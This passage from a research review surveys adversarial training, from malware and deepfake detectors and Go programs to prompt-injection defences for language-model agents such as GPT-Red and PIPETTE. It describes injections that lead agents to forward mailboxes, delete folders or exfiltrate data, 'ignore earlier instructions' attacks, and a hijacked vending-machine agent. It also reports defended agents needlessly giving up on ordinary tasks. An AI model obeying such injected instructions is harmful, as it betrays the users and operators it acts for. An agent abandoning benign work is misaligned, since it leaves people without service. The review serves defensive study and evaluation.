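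The text results fall in between. Misspellings affected the model's internal representation of a sentence in much the same way as synonyms, but covered a smaller range of cases. Training on one synonym attack protected the models about equally well against a second synonym attack, so the training examples don't have to match the real attack exactly. But even the best text model in the table misclassified more than half of the attacked texts.

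The right training examples can be worth a lot of extra computing time. The realistic malware attack took 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent. At that rate, the 1,500 examples used for retraining would take about 19 hours to make in sequence. That is a modest amount of time for raising accuracy under attack from 76 to 95 percent, especially since clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 90.6 to 91.2 percent. Producing new examples at every training step, as the standard method requires, would take far longer. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend trying a small number of unrealistic examples first, because in their experiments examples that didn't help in small numbers didn't help in large numbers either.

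### Intrusion and deepfake detectors

Two studies from 2026 report large improvements from adversarial training, but both tested the hardened models on attacks built against unhardened ones.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) studied network intrusion detectors, which classify traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi used 6.3 million traffic records, 15 types of model and eight attack methods. Each attack altered malicious records until they fooled a substitute neural network, and Alatawi then tried each altered record once on the detectors. Retraining the detectors on such records cut the average attack success rate from 56 to 25 percent. The abstract gives the starting rate as 41 percent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

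After adversarial training, success rates still varied widely between attacks. The single-step gradient attack succeeded 3 percent of the time and the multi-step version 5 percent, but an attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries to the substitute succeeded 44 percent of the time, and one that looks for the smallest effective change succeeded 39 percent. A simple ensemble of models without adversarial training held the smallest-change attack to 9 percent but let through as many as 98 percent of the multi-step gradient attacks. The best defence, an adversarially trained ensemble, reduced the average success rate to 3 percent. It stopped every attack except the query-based one, which succeeded 27 percent of the time.

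That 3 percent probably overstates how well the ensemble would resist a new attacker. Alatawi produced the training and test records with the same eight methods and the same substitute network. A separate classifier could tell with 97 percent accuracy which method had produced a record, so the methods evidently leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned to spot those traces, which a different attack might not leave. The attacks also altered the numerical features that describe traffic, not the traffic itself, so some of the records may not correspond to anything an intruder could send.

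*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tests hardened detectors of artificially altered faces, including on images less familiar to them. Researchers at the electronics company Thales trained five detectors on one collection of real and fake videos. They then attacked images from that collection and from a second one, whose fakes came from a different face-swapping method. They used three attack methods, all limited to changes of at most 9/255 per pixel, and created each attack image using an ordinary detector before submitting it to the hardened ones.

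The table shows average attack success rates in percent, with one attempt per image. Detectors in the third column were trained on attacks from a detector of the same design, and those in the fourth were trained on attacks from all five designs.

| Attacker's images and detector design | No adversarial training | Trained on all three attacks | Trained on all three attacks from five designs |
|---|---|---|---|
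| Same collection, same design | 85.7 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Same collection, different design | 68.7 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Different collection, same design | 53.0 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| Different collection, different design | 55.8 | 60.8 | 57.0 |

Training almost eliminated successful attacks on familiar images, and using several detector designs made the protection much broader. On unfamiliar images from a second collection, however, attacks succeeded slightly more often after the same training. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned the patterns that the attacks left on the first collection. The success rate on the second collection includes ordinary errors, because the study counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong. But these errors probably don't explain the increase, because the detectors' AUC on clean images from that collection rose from 79.8 to 82.1 with the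 three-attack training.

Leaving one attack out of the training had a similar effect. Even on familiar images and with a matching design, the omitted attack succeeded 30 to 36 percent of the time. With both an unfamiliar collection and a different design, training on an attack designed for deepfake detectors worked best, but it only lowered the success rate from 55.8 to 48.9 percent. Adversarial training barely affected clean performance. On the first collection, AUC stayed between 94.3 and 95.5 under every training plan in the published comparison, against 95.4 for the ordinary detectors. A company could therefore add adversarial training, see no loss on its usual tests, and not notice that its detector had become more vulnerable to attacks on new material.

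### Hardened models as a source of attacks

Both studies assumed that attackers would build their attacks on ordinary models, but an attacker can also use an adversarially trained one. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image-classification architectures and obtained an ordinary version of each. To keep the experiment manageable, they measured transfer on a subset of the models, with 8 as sources for the attacks and 16 larger ones as targets. They used each source model to alter 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then submitted the images to the targets without querying them first.

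Ordinary targets had an average accuracy of 32.9 percent against attacks from ordinary models and 26.6 percent against attacks from hardened models. The difference was much larger for hardened targets, whose accuracy was 48.1 percent against attacks from ordinary models and 13.2 percent against attacks from other hardened models.

Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features that hardened models learn. Ordinary models often rely on fine textures peculiar to one network. In the examples the researchers examined, hardened models relied more on the shapes of objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs. Other models use those shapes too, so a change that disrupts them is more likely to transfer. The evidence for this explanation, a visual comparison of a few images, is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

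The models in the 13.2 percent result had trained with a budget of only 2/255, so the attacks were eight times larger than any they had seen in training. Hardened models also started from a lower clean accuracy, mostly between 55 and 69 percent. Neither fact explains why the same targets did so much better against attacks built on ordinary models. A company that tests its hardened classifier only with attacks of that kind may therefore greatly overestimate the classifier's resistance. Publishing a hardened model also helps attackers build better transfer attacks on other people's models.

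### Attackers who train against the defence

A determined attacker would go further and develop a new attack against the hardened model. The clearest evidence on this comes from programs that play the board game Go. They aren't classifiers in the usual sense, but their neural networks evaluate positions, and attackers can exploit errors in those evaluations.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. The program won 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's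 help.

A Go program should be easy to defend because only a limited set of moves is legal on each turn. It is also built solely to play well against every opponent, so normal strength and robustness don't fundamentally conflict. KataGo's developer began adversarial training in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker.

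Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then continued training the attacker against the hardened program. Using 8 percent as much computing as the defence had, the attacker raised its win rate from zero back to 92 percent with only a slight variation on its old strategy. They also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, that won 91 percent of games at a moderate search setting. After KataGo's developer added examples of the newer attacks to the training, another variant of the ring attack still won 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions before each move.

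Next, the team ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender, won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The training did help, since that attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. The last attacker from the nine rounds, trained with 26 percent as much computing as the defender, still won 42 percent of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions. Replacing KataGo's network with a different architecture didn't remove the weakness either. The new program lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

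*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. An attacking program learned to cause wrong answers 91.2 percent of the time. Adversarial training cut this to 16.2 percent but also lowered clean accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 percent. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the hardened network. Successful attacks at the original weak point fell by 96 percent, but the new attacker found another that the first had never used.

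Tseng and colleagues found that training a defender to resist any one fixed attack took little computing. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as the defender's own training over the nine rounds. The researchers suggest developing faster ways to generate varied attacks, or updating the defender while attackers are still probing it. An organisation that already collects real attacks, as antivirus firms and banks do, can get training examples with less computing, although those examples cover only what attackers have done so far.

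## Does training on attacks protect language-model agents?

The Go experiments showed that defenders need a steady supply of new attacks to train on. OpenAI has built such a supply for language-model agents, and training on it has made its models much harder to hijack. But OpenAI has not published results from the kind of test that defeated KataGo's defences, in which a new attacker trains against the finished model. Other research shows that an agent trained on thousands of successful attacks can still fall to an unfamiliar one.

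### What changes when the input is text

Attacks on agents, unlike attacks on image classifiers, don't have to stay within a perturbation budget. An outsider who emails the bank's assistant can write anything, at any length. Standard adversarial training assumes that features vary continuously and that the attacker changes them only slightly. Neither assumption suits text, as Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. The inner maximization in Mądry and colleagues' objective therefore has no clear set of inputs to search over, so developers rely on people, templates or other language models to write the training attacks.

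The right response to an attack is also more complicated for an agent than for a classifier. A hardened fraud classifier only has to give an altered payment the same label as before. But suppose an employee asks the bank's assistant to summarise the day's emails from suppliers, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The assistant has to ignore that instruction and still use the rest of the email. If it stops whenever it sees something suspicious, it blocks the attack but doesn't finish the summary, and anyone can disable it by sending it suspicious text.

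For this reason, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents against prompt injection, uses two measures besides attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the user asked. An assistant that forwards the mailbox and then writes a perfect summary still scores a success on utility under attack, so that figure means little without the attack success rate.

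### Training on fixed attacks

The first defences of this kind trained models on attacks prepared in advance. StruQ trains a model to respond to a document containing an injection as it would to the clean document. SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign train on pairs of responses to the same injected document, making the response that does the user's task more likely relative to the one that follows the injection.

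These methods work well against other fixed attacks. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which each fixed attack gets one try. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such figures are misleading because real attackers adjust to the defence.

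The team tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some attacks used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to produce outputs that earn a reward. Others used a search in which a language model repeatedly changes an attack and keeps the versions that come closest to working. The search raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2 to 96 percent. Reinforcement learning defeated StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model.

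Most of the attack success rates across the 12 defences were above 90 percent, although the developers of most of the defences had reported rates near zero. The other nine defences, which rely on wording added to the prompt or on checks outside the model, did little better. Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

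The bank cannot infer from the 96 percent figure how soon an outsider would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, not how many tries that would take. They consider this the proper standard for a defence presented as robust, and security engineers would generally agree. A defence that fails this test may still help an organisation that only wants to discourage casual attackers.

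Nasr and colleagues compare the failures with early work on image models, where training against weak or precomputed attacks also gave little protection. They argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the training program searches for new attacks as the model changes, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Their objection leaves open whether training could work for agents if it included such a search.

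### How GPT-Red trains

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI put this idea into practice. OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections. It learns by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders train at the same time, each learning from what the other does.

Under the threat model, GPT-Red may alter one tool response, such as an email or a search result, or a few unimportant files that the defending agent will read. It may not alter the agent's standing instructions or how its tools work. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can also try a limited number of attacks on the defender, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response and how probable the defender's words were. A stranger who emails the bank's assistant would normally see much less.

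GPT-Red tests an attack by saving it in a file and sending the file to a querying tool. The tool inserts the attack into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns a record of the run, with comments from other models acting as judges. GPT-Red can then revise the attack and try again. Wallace and colleagues tested this tool using an attacking model with fixed parameters. Revising an attack over a series of queries worked more often than making the same number of separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

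Each round of self-play starts with a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a folder or sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red experiments with the querying tool and then submits a final attack. Software and judging models check that the attack is valid, for example that it fits the format of the tool response it replaces. An invalid attack earns no reward. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task from the point where the altered text appears. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

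The tasks mostly come from OpenAI's ordinary training material, so OpenAI can produce attacks for new abilities as it adds them. The tasks include web browsing, email, calendars and programming, and in some of them GPT-Red hides the instruction in an image.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including some that strongly resisted particular kinds of attack, so that GPT-Red had to look for each one's weaknesses. In one early run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

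In smaller experiments, the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacks succeeded less often until the attacker found another. The attacker started with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later used more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. Defenders trained against this adapting attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker had the querying tool.

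OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. Few organisations that use language models could afford to repeat it, but those that use the models OpenAI hardened benefit from it.

### Results against people and against GPT-5.6

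GPT-Red found more working attacks than people did in scenarios from a 2025 public contest. Wallace and colleagues removed the contestants' attacks and had models write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants without querying the target and better with queries, but GPT-Red did best. The comparison covers only scenarios the contest organisers set up, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people might think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

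GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a working agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, as it had done with attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, with queries allowed, it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time, averaged across attempts. Wallace and colleagues do not state how many attempts each scenario allowed. The rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. The test left out the protections OpenAI places around its models, so a real attacker should do worse.

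GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the contest, based on grades in which a person had corrected one mistake. The models improved just as much on a different problem, in which a user directly tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2 percent of the attacks that imitated the model's reasoning, and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9 percent.

GPT-5.6 scored lower on harder tests. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each kind of task, and all the programming tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks. Grading errors and ambiguous cases explain some of the failures, but the low end suggests that attacks from outside the training set remain a serious problem, even for a model trained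 against attacks at this scale.

Self-play answers the criticism that defenders train on fixed attacks, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would pass a test like the one Meta-SecAlign failed. The contest attacks were written against earlier models, and Meta-SecAlign also did well against old attacks. GPT-Red did adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 through queries, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned their patterns, much as Alatawi's intrusion detectors may have learned to spot traces of familiar attack methods.

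A stronger test would be to keep training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and then measure GPT-Red's success rate again. Wallace and colleagues report no such experiment. KataGo's defences failed a test of this kind, and an agent that reads email has to withstand a wider range of attacks than a Go program, whose opponents can make only legal moves.

The training's effect on ordinary work is also unclear. Wallace and colleagues set out to measure needless refusals, among other things, but they report no figures for them and do not compare usefulness on benign tasks with and without the training. They describe robustness as far from solved. GPT-Red has been trained less on images, jailbreaks and attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation, and OpenAI plans to extend its training in all three areas.

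### Many attacks, few strategies

Other attack generators also repeat themselves, as GPT-Red did early on. He et al. studied two published generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Each generator attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model whose parameters are public, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282.

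The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks. They used three attacks that neither copy had seen, one fixed and two adaptive, with up to about 250 tries per task for the adaptive ones, and reported the most damaging attack for each copy. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks did worse, although PISmith had looked like the better tester. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that attackers hijacked that copy on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

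He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, imitation, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took when no attack was present. They also tested a third attack generator of their own, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked by the most damaging of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
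|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four rows, but in two of those the difference is only one or two tasks. Even a gap at least as large as the one between 19 and 11, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good for training and the two sets of results were independent. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that a larger collection of successful attacks must produce a safer agent, but it doesn't show that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

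He and colleagues suggest that this happens because the generators repeat a few strategies in new words. A generator is rewarded whenever an attack works, so once it finds a successful strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, the reward does little to push it toward others. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent may therefore train on thousands of attacks but learn to resist only a few strategies.

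To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, ignoring its wording and target. An algorithm condensed the descriptions into 32 basic strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. Both generators still found successful attacks, but few of these added anything new.

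PIPETTE-Red uses the same kind of score to reward new strategies. In addition to the usual reward for success, it receives

s × (1 − e),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and e is the score for how well the strategies found so far explain the attack. A reworded version of an old attack has an e close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The list of strategies grows during training, so a strategy that was once new stops earning the bonus. PIPETTE-Red's collection reached a score of about 0.6 on the unfamiliar attacks, three times RL-Hammer's.

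Agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks were the most robust in every row of the table. PIPETTE-Red also collected more attacks than the other two, which might account for part of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B, though, it collected only 16 percent more than PISmith, and the number of hijacked tasks fell from 19 to 8, so the variety of the attacks is a more plausible cause than their number. The researchers caution that they haven't compared the strategy-rating model's ratings with human judgement, or shown that repetition is the only cause of the weaker results.

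### Keeping the agent useful

The agents with low attack success rates after imitation training in that table also became worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before retraining, but only 15 after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16 after imitation training on PISmith's. He et al. suspect that the agents had learned to give up whenever a document contained something phrased as a command. An agent that gives up often is harder to hijack, so a low attack success rate on its own can make a poor agent look safe.

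Reinforcement learning usually preserved more benign utility, because it rewards an agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. But it scores the task only as a whole. An agent that ignores the injection and then stops too early scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

The second half of the system, PIPETTE-Blue, makes two changes to this training. The agent learns to check, before each action, whether the latest material it has read contains any instructions, and whether the action it is planning serves what the user asked for. It also receives a reward for each token it writes, based on

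log [ p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it) ].

The trainers can calculate this because they know where they put the injection. For each token the agent wrote, they compare how likely it would have been with a note instructing the agent to ignore the injection and with a note instructing it to obey. Tokens that are more likely with the first note earn a positive reward. The notes are used only in training.

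With both changes, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before any retraining, and Llama-8B completed 40, up from 39. Those gains are too small to mean much, but the training evidently did no serious harm. Fixed attacks, given one try each, succeeded against the two models less than 0.5% of the time on average.

The next table shows how the complete system did against two adaptive searches on the same 40 tasks. The tree search could make up to 250 tries per task and the genetic search up to 248. SecOPD, another training method, teaches an agent to act as a copy of itself would if the injection were absent. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to give some sources of instructions priority over others, so the model in its first row already had some protection.

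| Model | Added training | Hijacked by tree search, of 40 | Hijacked by genetic search, of 40 | Utility under genetic search (%) | Benign utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | none | 3 | 7 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 | 17.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 | 30.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 16 | 28 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
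| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 20 | 37 | 85.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 | 82.5 | 49.5 |

On the two larger models, PIPETTE cut successful hijackings by about nine-tenths and left benign utility almost unchanged. The unprotected Llama-8B's low hijacking rate probably reflects limited ability rather than resistance to attacks, since an agent that fails most ordinary tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too.

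The 40 tasks are all ones on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B, which is why He and colleagues chose them. That selection made the test more severe, and it means the rates describe known weak points rather than the average task.

The attackers, however, were weak. A model with only four billion parameters wrote the attacks, and its instructions didn't explain how PIPETTE works. The genetic search broke Meta-SecAlign on only 5 of 40 tasks, whereas the same method broke it 96 percent of the time in Nasr and colleagues' study. Llama-8B's general weakness may explain much of that difference, and a less capable attacking model may explain some of it. The results are therefore better evidence that PIPETTE improves on earlier training methods than that it would withstand a determined expert.

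PIPETTE also attacks the original model only once, before the retraining. He and colleagues acknowledge that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. The two approaches could be combined, since GPT-Red's self-play looks for such weaknesses throughout training and PIPETTE measures variety more directly. A second round of PIPETTE might be hard to start, because the attack generator learns from its successes and would have very few against the hardened agent.

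### The number of tries behind a published rate

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on the model in a restricted programming environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on.

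The same model can therefore look almost immune or easy to hijack, depending on where it works and how long the attacker persists. Repeated attempts on an agent are also not independent. If each had a separate 17.8 percent chance, 25 attempts would succeed at least once more than 99 percent of the time. Yet about a fifth of the cases had not been broken after 200 attempts, so some must be much harder to break than others. Extrapolating from a one-try rate would overstate the risk in those cases and understate it in the easy ones.

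A published attack success rate can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is known. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks in programming tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, the protection is very strong. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed about 56 percent of the time. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, a closely related model, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since released successors to these models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

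For the bank's email assistant, the rate after many tries is usually more relevant, because an outsider can easily send 200 emails. The outsider may not see how the assistant responded, which makes the attack harder to improve, but a message arriving at the outside address shows that one of the 200 worked.

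## How often are deployed models attacked in ways that hardening would stop?

Whether hardening is worth the cost depends on how often attacks succeed, how often people attempt them, and whether they use methods that a hardened model would resist. The evidence on the last two is thin, but it suggests that people regularly try to fool deployed classifiers, mostly with simple tricks or by bypassing the model. The two main reviews don't cover prompt injection, so they are a poor guide to attacks on language-model agents.

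In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30 percent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found little sign of this. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Keyword searches miss incidents described in other words, so the team, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, also looked at working systems.

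### Cheap tricks against a phishing detector

A security company let the researchers examine the records of its phishing detector, a set of image classifiers that check screenshots of web pages for signs such as a copied logo or a login form. The detector scores each page and passes borderline ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 were borderline. The researchers focused on imitations of the 40 websites that phishers targeted most that month.

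Two of them looked through 4,600 borderline pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one at a time. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. On six pages they left out both the logo and the name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. A phisher could have made all of these changes without using a gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone had used one to work out some of them, because a finished page doesn't show how its author made it.

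If the remaining borderline pages were similar, the full set would contain about 200 deceptive pages, or at most about one in every thousand that the detector analysed. The true share could be much higher, because the analysts would never have seen a phishing page that the detector confidently scored as harmless, and the most successful attacks get such scores.

Hardening could probably stop some of these attacks. The company could train its classifiers on blurred, cropped and restyled logos collected from its own records. A logo classifier can't detect a page that has no logo, so another part of the system has to catch those pages.

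### Reaching the model

Other defences stop some attackers before they reach the model. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, and the classifiers that judge a post's content are in the last. The earlier layers check whether a script or bot is at work, whether the person got access to the account legitimately, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's, for instance by acting unusually fast. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The bot check also stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need.

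Skilled people can still evade a classifier when they have enough access and time. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to a visitor. They could try as often as they liked, and after each attempt they saw the detectors' estimated probability of phishing. Four teams got every page past every detector.

The number of queries a team used is a misleading measure of its effort. The winning team used 320, but it consisted of two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work. They made their last submission on day 42, the final day, partly because they had waited to see how their rivals did. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries but seems to have automated its search, which probably took little human work. One person working alone came third with 608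 queries and finished on day 12, so evasion took a single expert less than two weeks. If phishers seldom go to that much trouble, it is probably because blurring a logo is quicker and often works.

Academic research has concentrated on other kinds of attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent considered only neural networks and 63 percent used images, while 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only a fifth included experiments on real machine learning systems. The papers are good evidence of which attacks are possible, but they contain little about what attackers actually do. In a public discussion quoted in the review, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why this kind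 of attack should take priority when many more common ones already get past detection.

### Eight attacks described as real

Raff and colleagues instead started from eight documented attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They left out any case that had no other detailed source or relied only on human effort, and added some well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. Leaving out attacks done by hand excludes much of what phishers do, so the list can't show how often models are attacked. It is more useful as evidence of what would have prevented each attack.

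The researchers looked for six reasons to discount a case:

- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.
- Ordinary security measures would have largely prevented it.
- It took place only in a laboratory, on prepared data.
- Academics carried it out realistically, but without malice.
- Outsiders reported the flaw and the owner responded, with no confirmed criminal use.

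| Case | Reasons for discounting it | Main remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Cylance's antivirus product | Outsiders reported it | Hardening |
| Copy of Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders reported it; little gain for an attacker | None needed |
| Chinese tax-invoice fraud | Ordinary security would have largely prevented it | Stronger identity checks |
| Leak of a face-recognition company's data and code | Outsiders reported it | Offline storage and marked data, then hardening |
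| Copy of a translation model | Laboratory work without malice; little gain for an attacker | None needed |
| Hat that defeats face recognition | Laboratory work; easier methods exist; the hat attracts attention | Cropping and varying thresholds |
| Sound that fools a voice-recognition check | Laboratory work; ordinary security would help; little gain for an attacker | Accepting only registered devices |
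| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None | None needed |

Only the tax fraud clearly involved criminals who profited from the attack. Hardening was the main remedy only for the Cylance bypass.

Cylance's antivirus product combined a machine learning detector with a list of trusted content to prevent false alarms. Outsiders worked out from the product what the list contained and inserted strings from it into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Anyone could have done this, because antivirus companies sell their products to home users, who can take them apart. The method was a new version of the "good word" attack, in which spammers add innocent words to a message to get it past a filter.

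Raff and colleagues regard hardening as one of the few practical remedies in this case, and they report that Cylance's response included it. Hardening can be done without adversarial training. For example, they cite monotonic classification, which restricts the model so that adding content to a file can never lower its malware score, and an attacker therefore gains nothing by inserting harmless strings.

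Proofpoint's spam filter added information about its analysis to the emails it processed. Outsiders collected this information, trained a copy of the filter on it, and used the copy to develop a transfer attack on the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the attack left other parts of Proofpoint's detection system untouched. However, they base this on the response from Proofpoint, which has an interest in playing down the flaw. Removing the added information from outgoing copies of the emails would have made the filter harder to copy without changing the model.

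In the tax fraud, a Chinese government office used face recognition to confirm who was submitting an invoice. Criminals stole photographs and used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would. They sent invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. The face-recognition model may have matched the faces correctly, since they belonged to the people whose identities the criminals were using. If so, training it to resist small changes to an image would not have prevented the fraud.

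A hardened deepfake detector might have helped, although the hardened detectors that Serrano and colleagues tested lost their advantage on unfamiliar material. Raff and colleagues instead recommend fingerprints or, better still, registering in person and then signing invoices with a cryptographic key.

### Where attackers can obtain the model

Across the eight cases, hardening seemed most useful when a breach had already exposed a company's data or model, or when the company had to put the model on customers' devices, where a motivated attacker could study it. Any company that builds on a publicly available model without changing it much takes a similar risk, as Gmail did with Magika.

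Elsewhere, Raff and colleagues expect few attacks. For an average company, they rate the likelihood of poisoning and white-box evasion as close to zero, black-box evasion as low, and evasion by someone with partial knowledge of the model as medium, the highest rating they give. They consider white-box evasion unlikely because anyone who has broken in far enough to attempt it usually has easier ways to do harm. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record.

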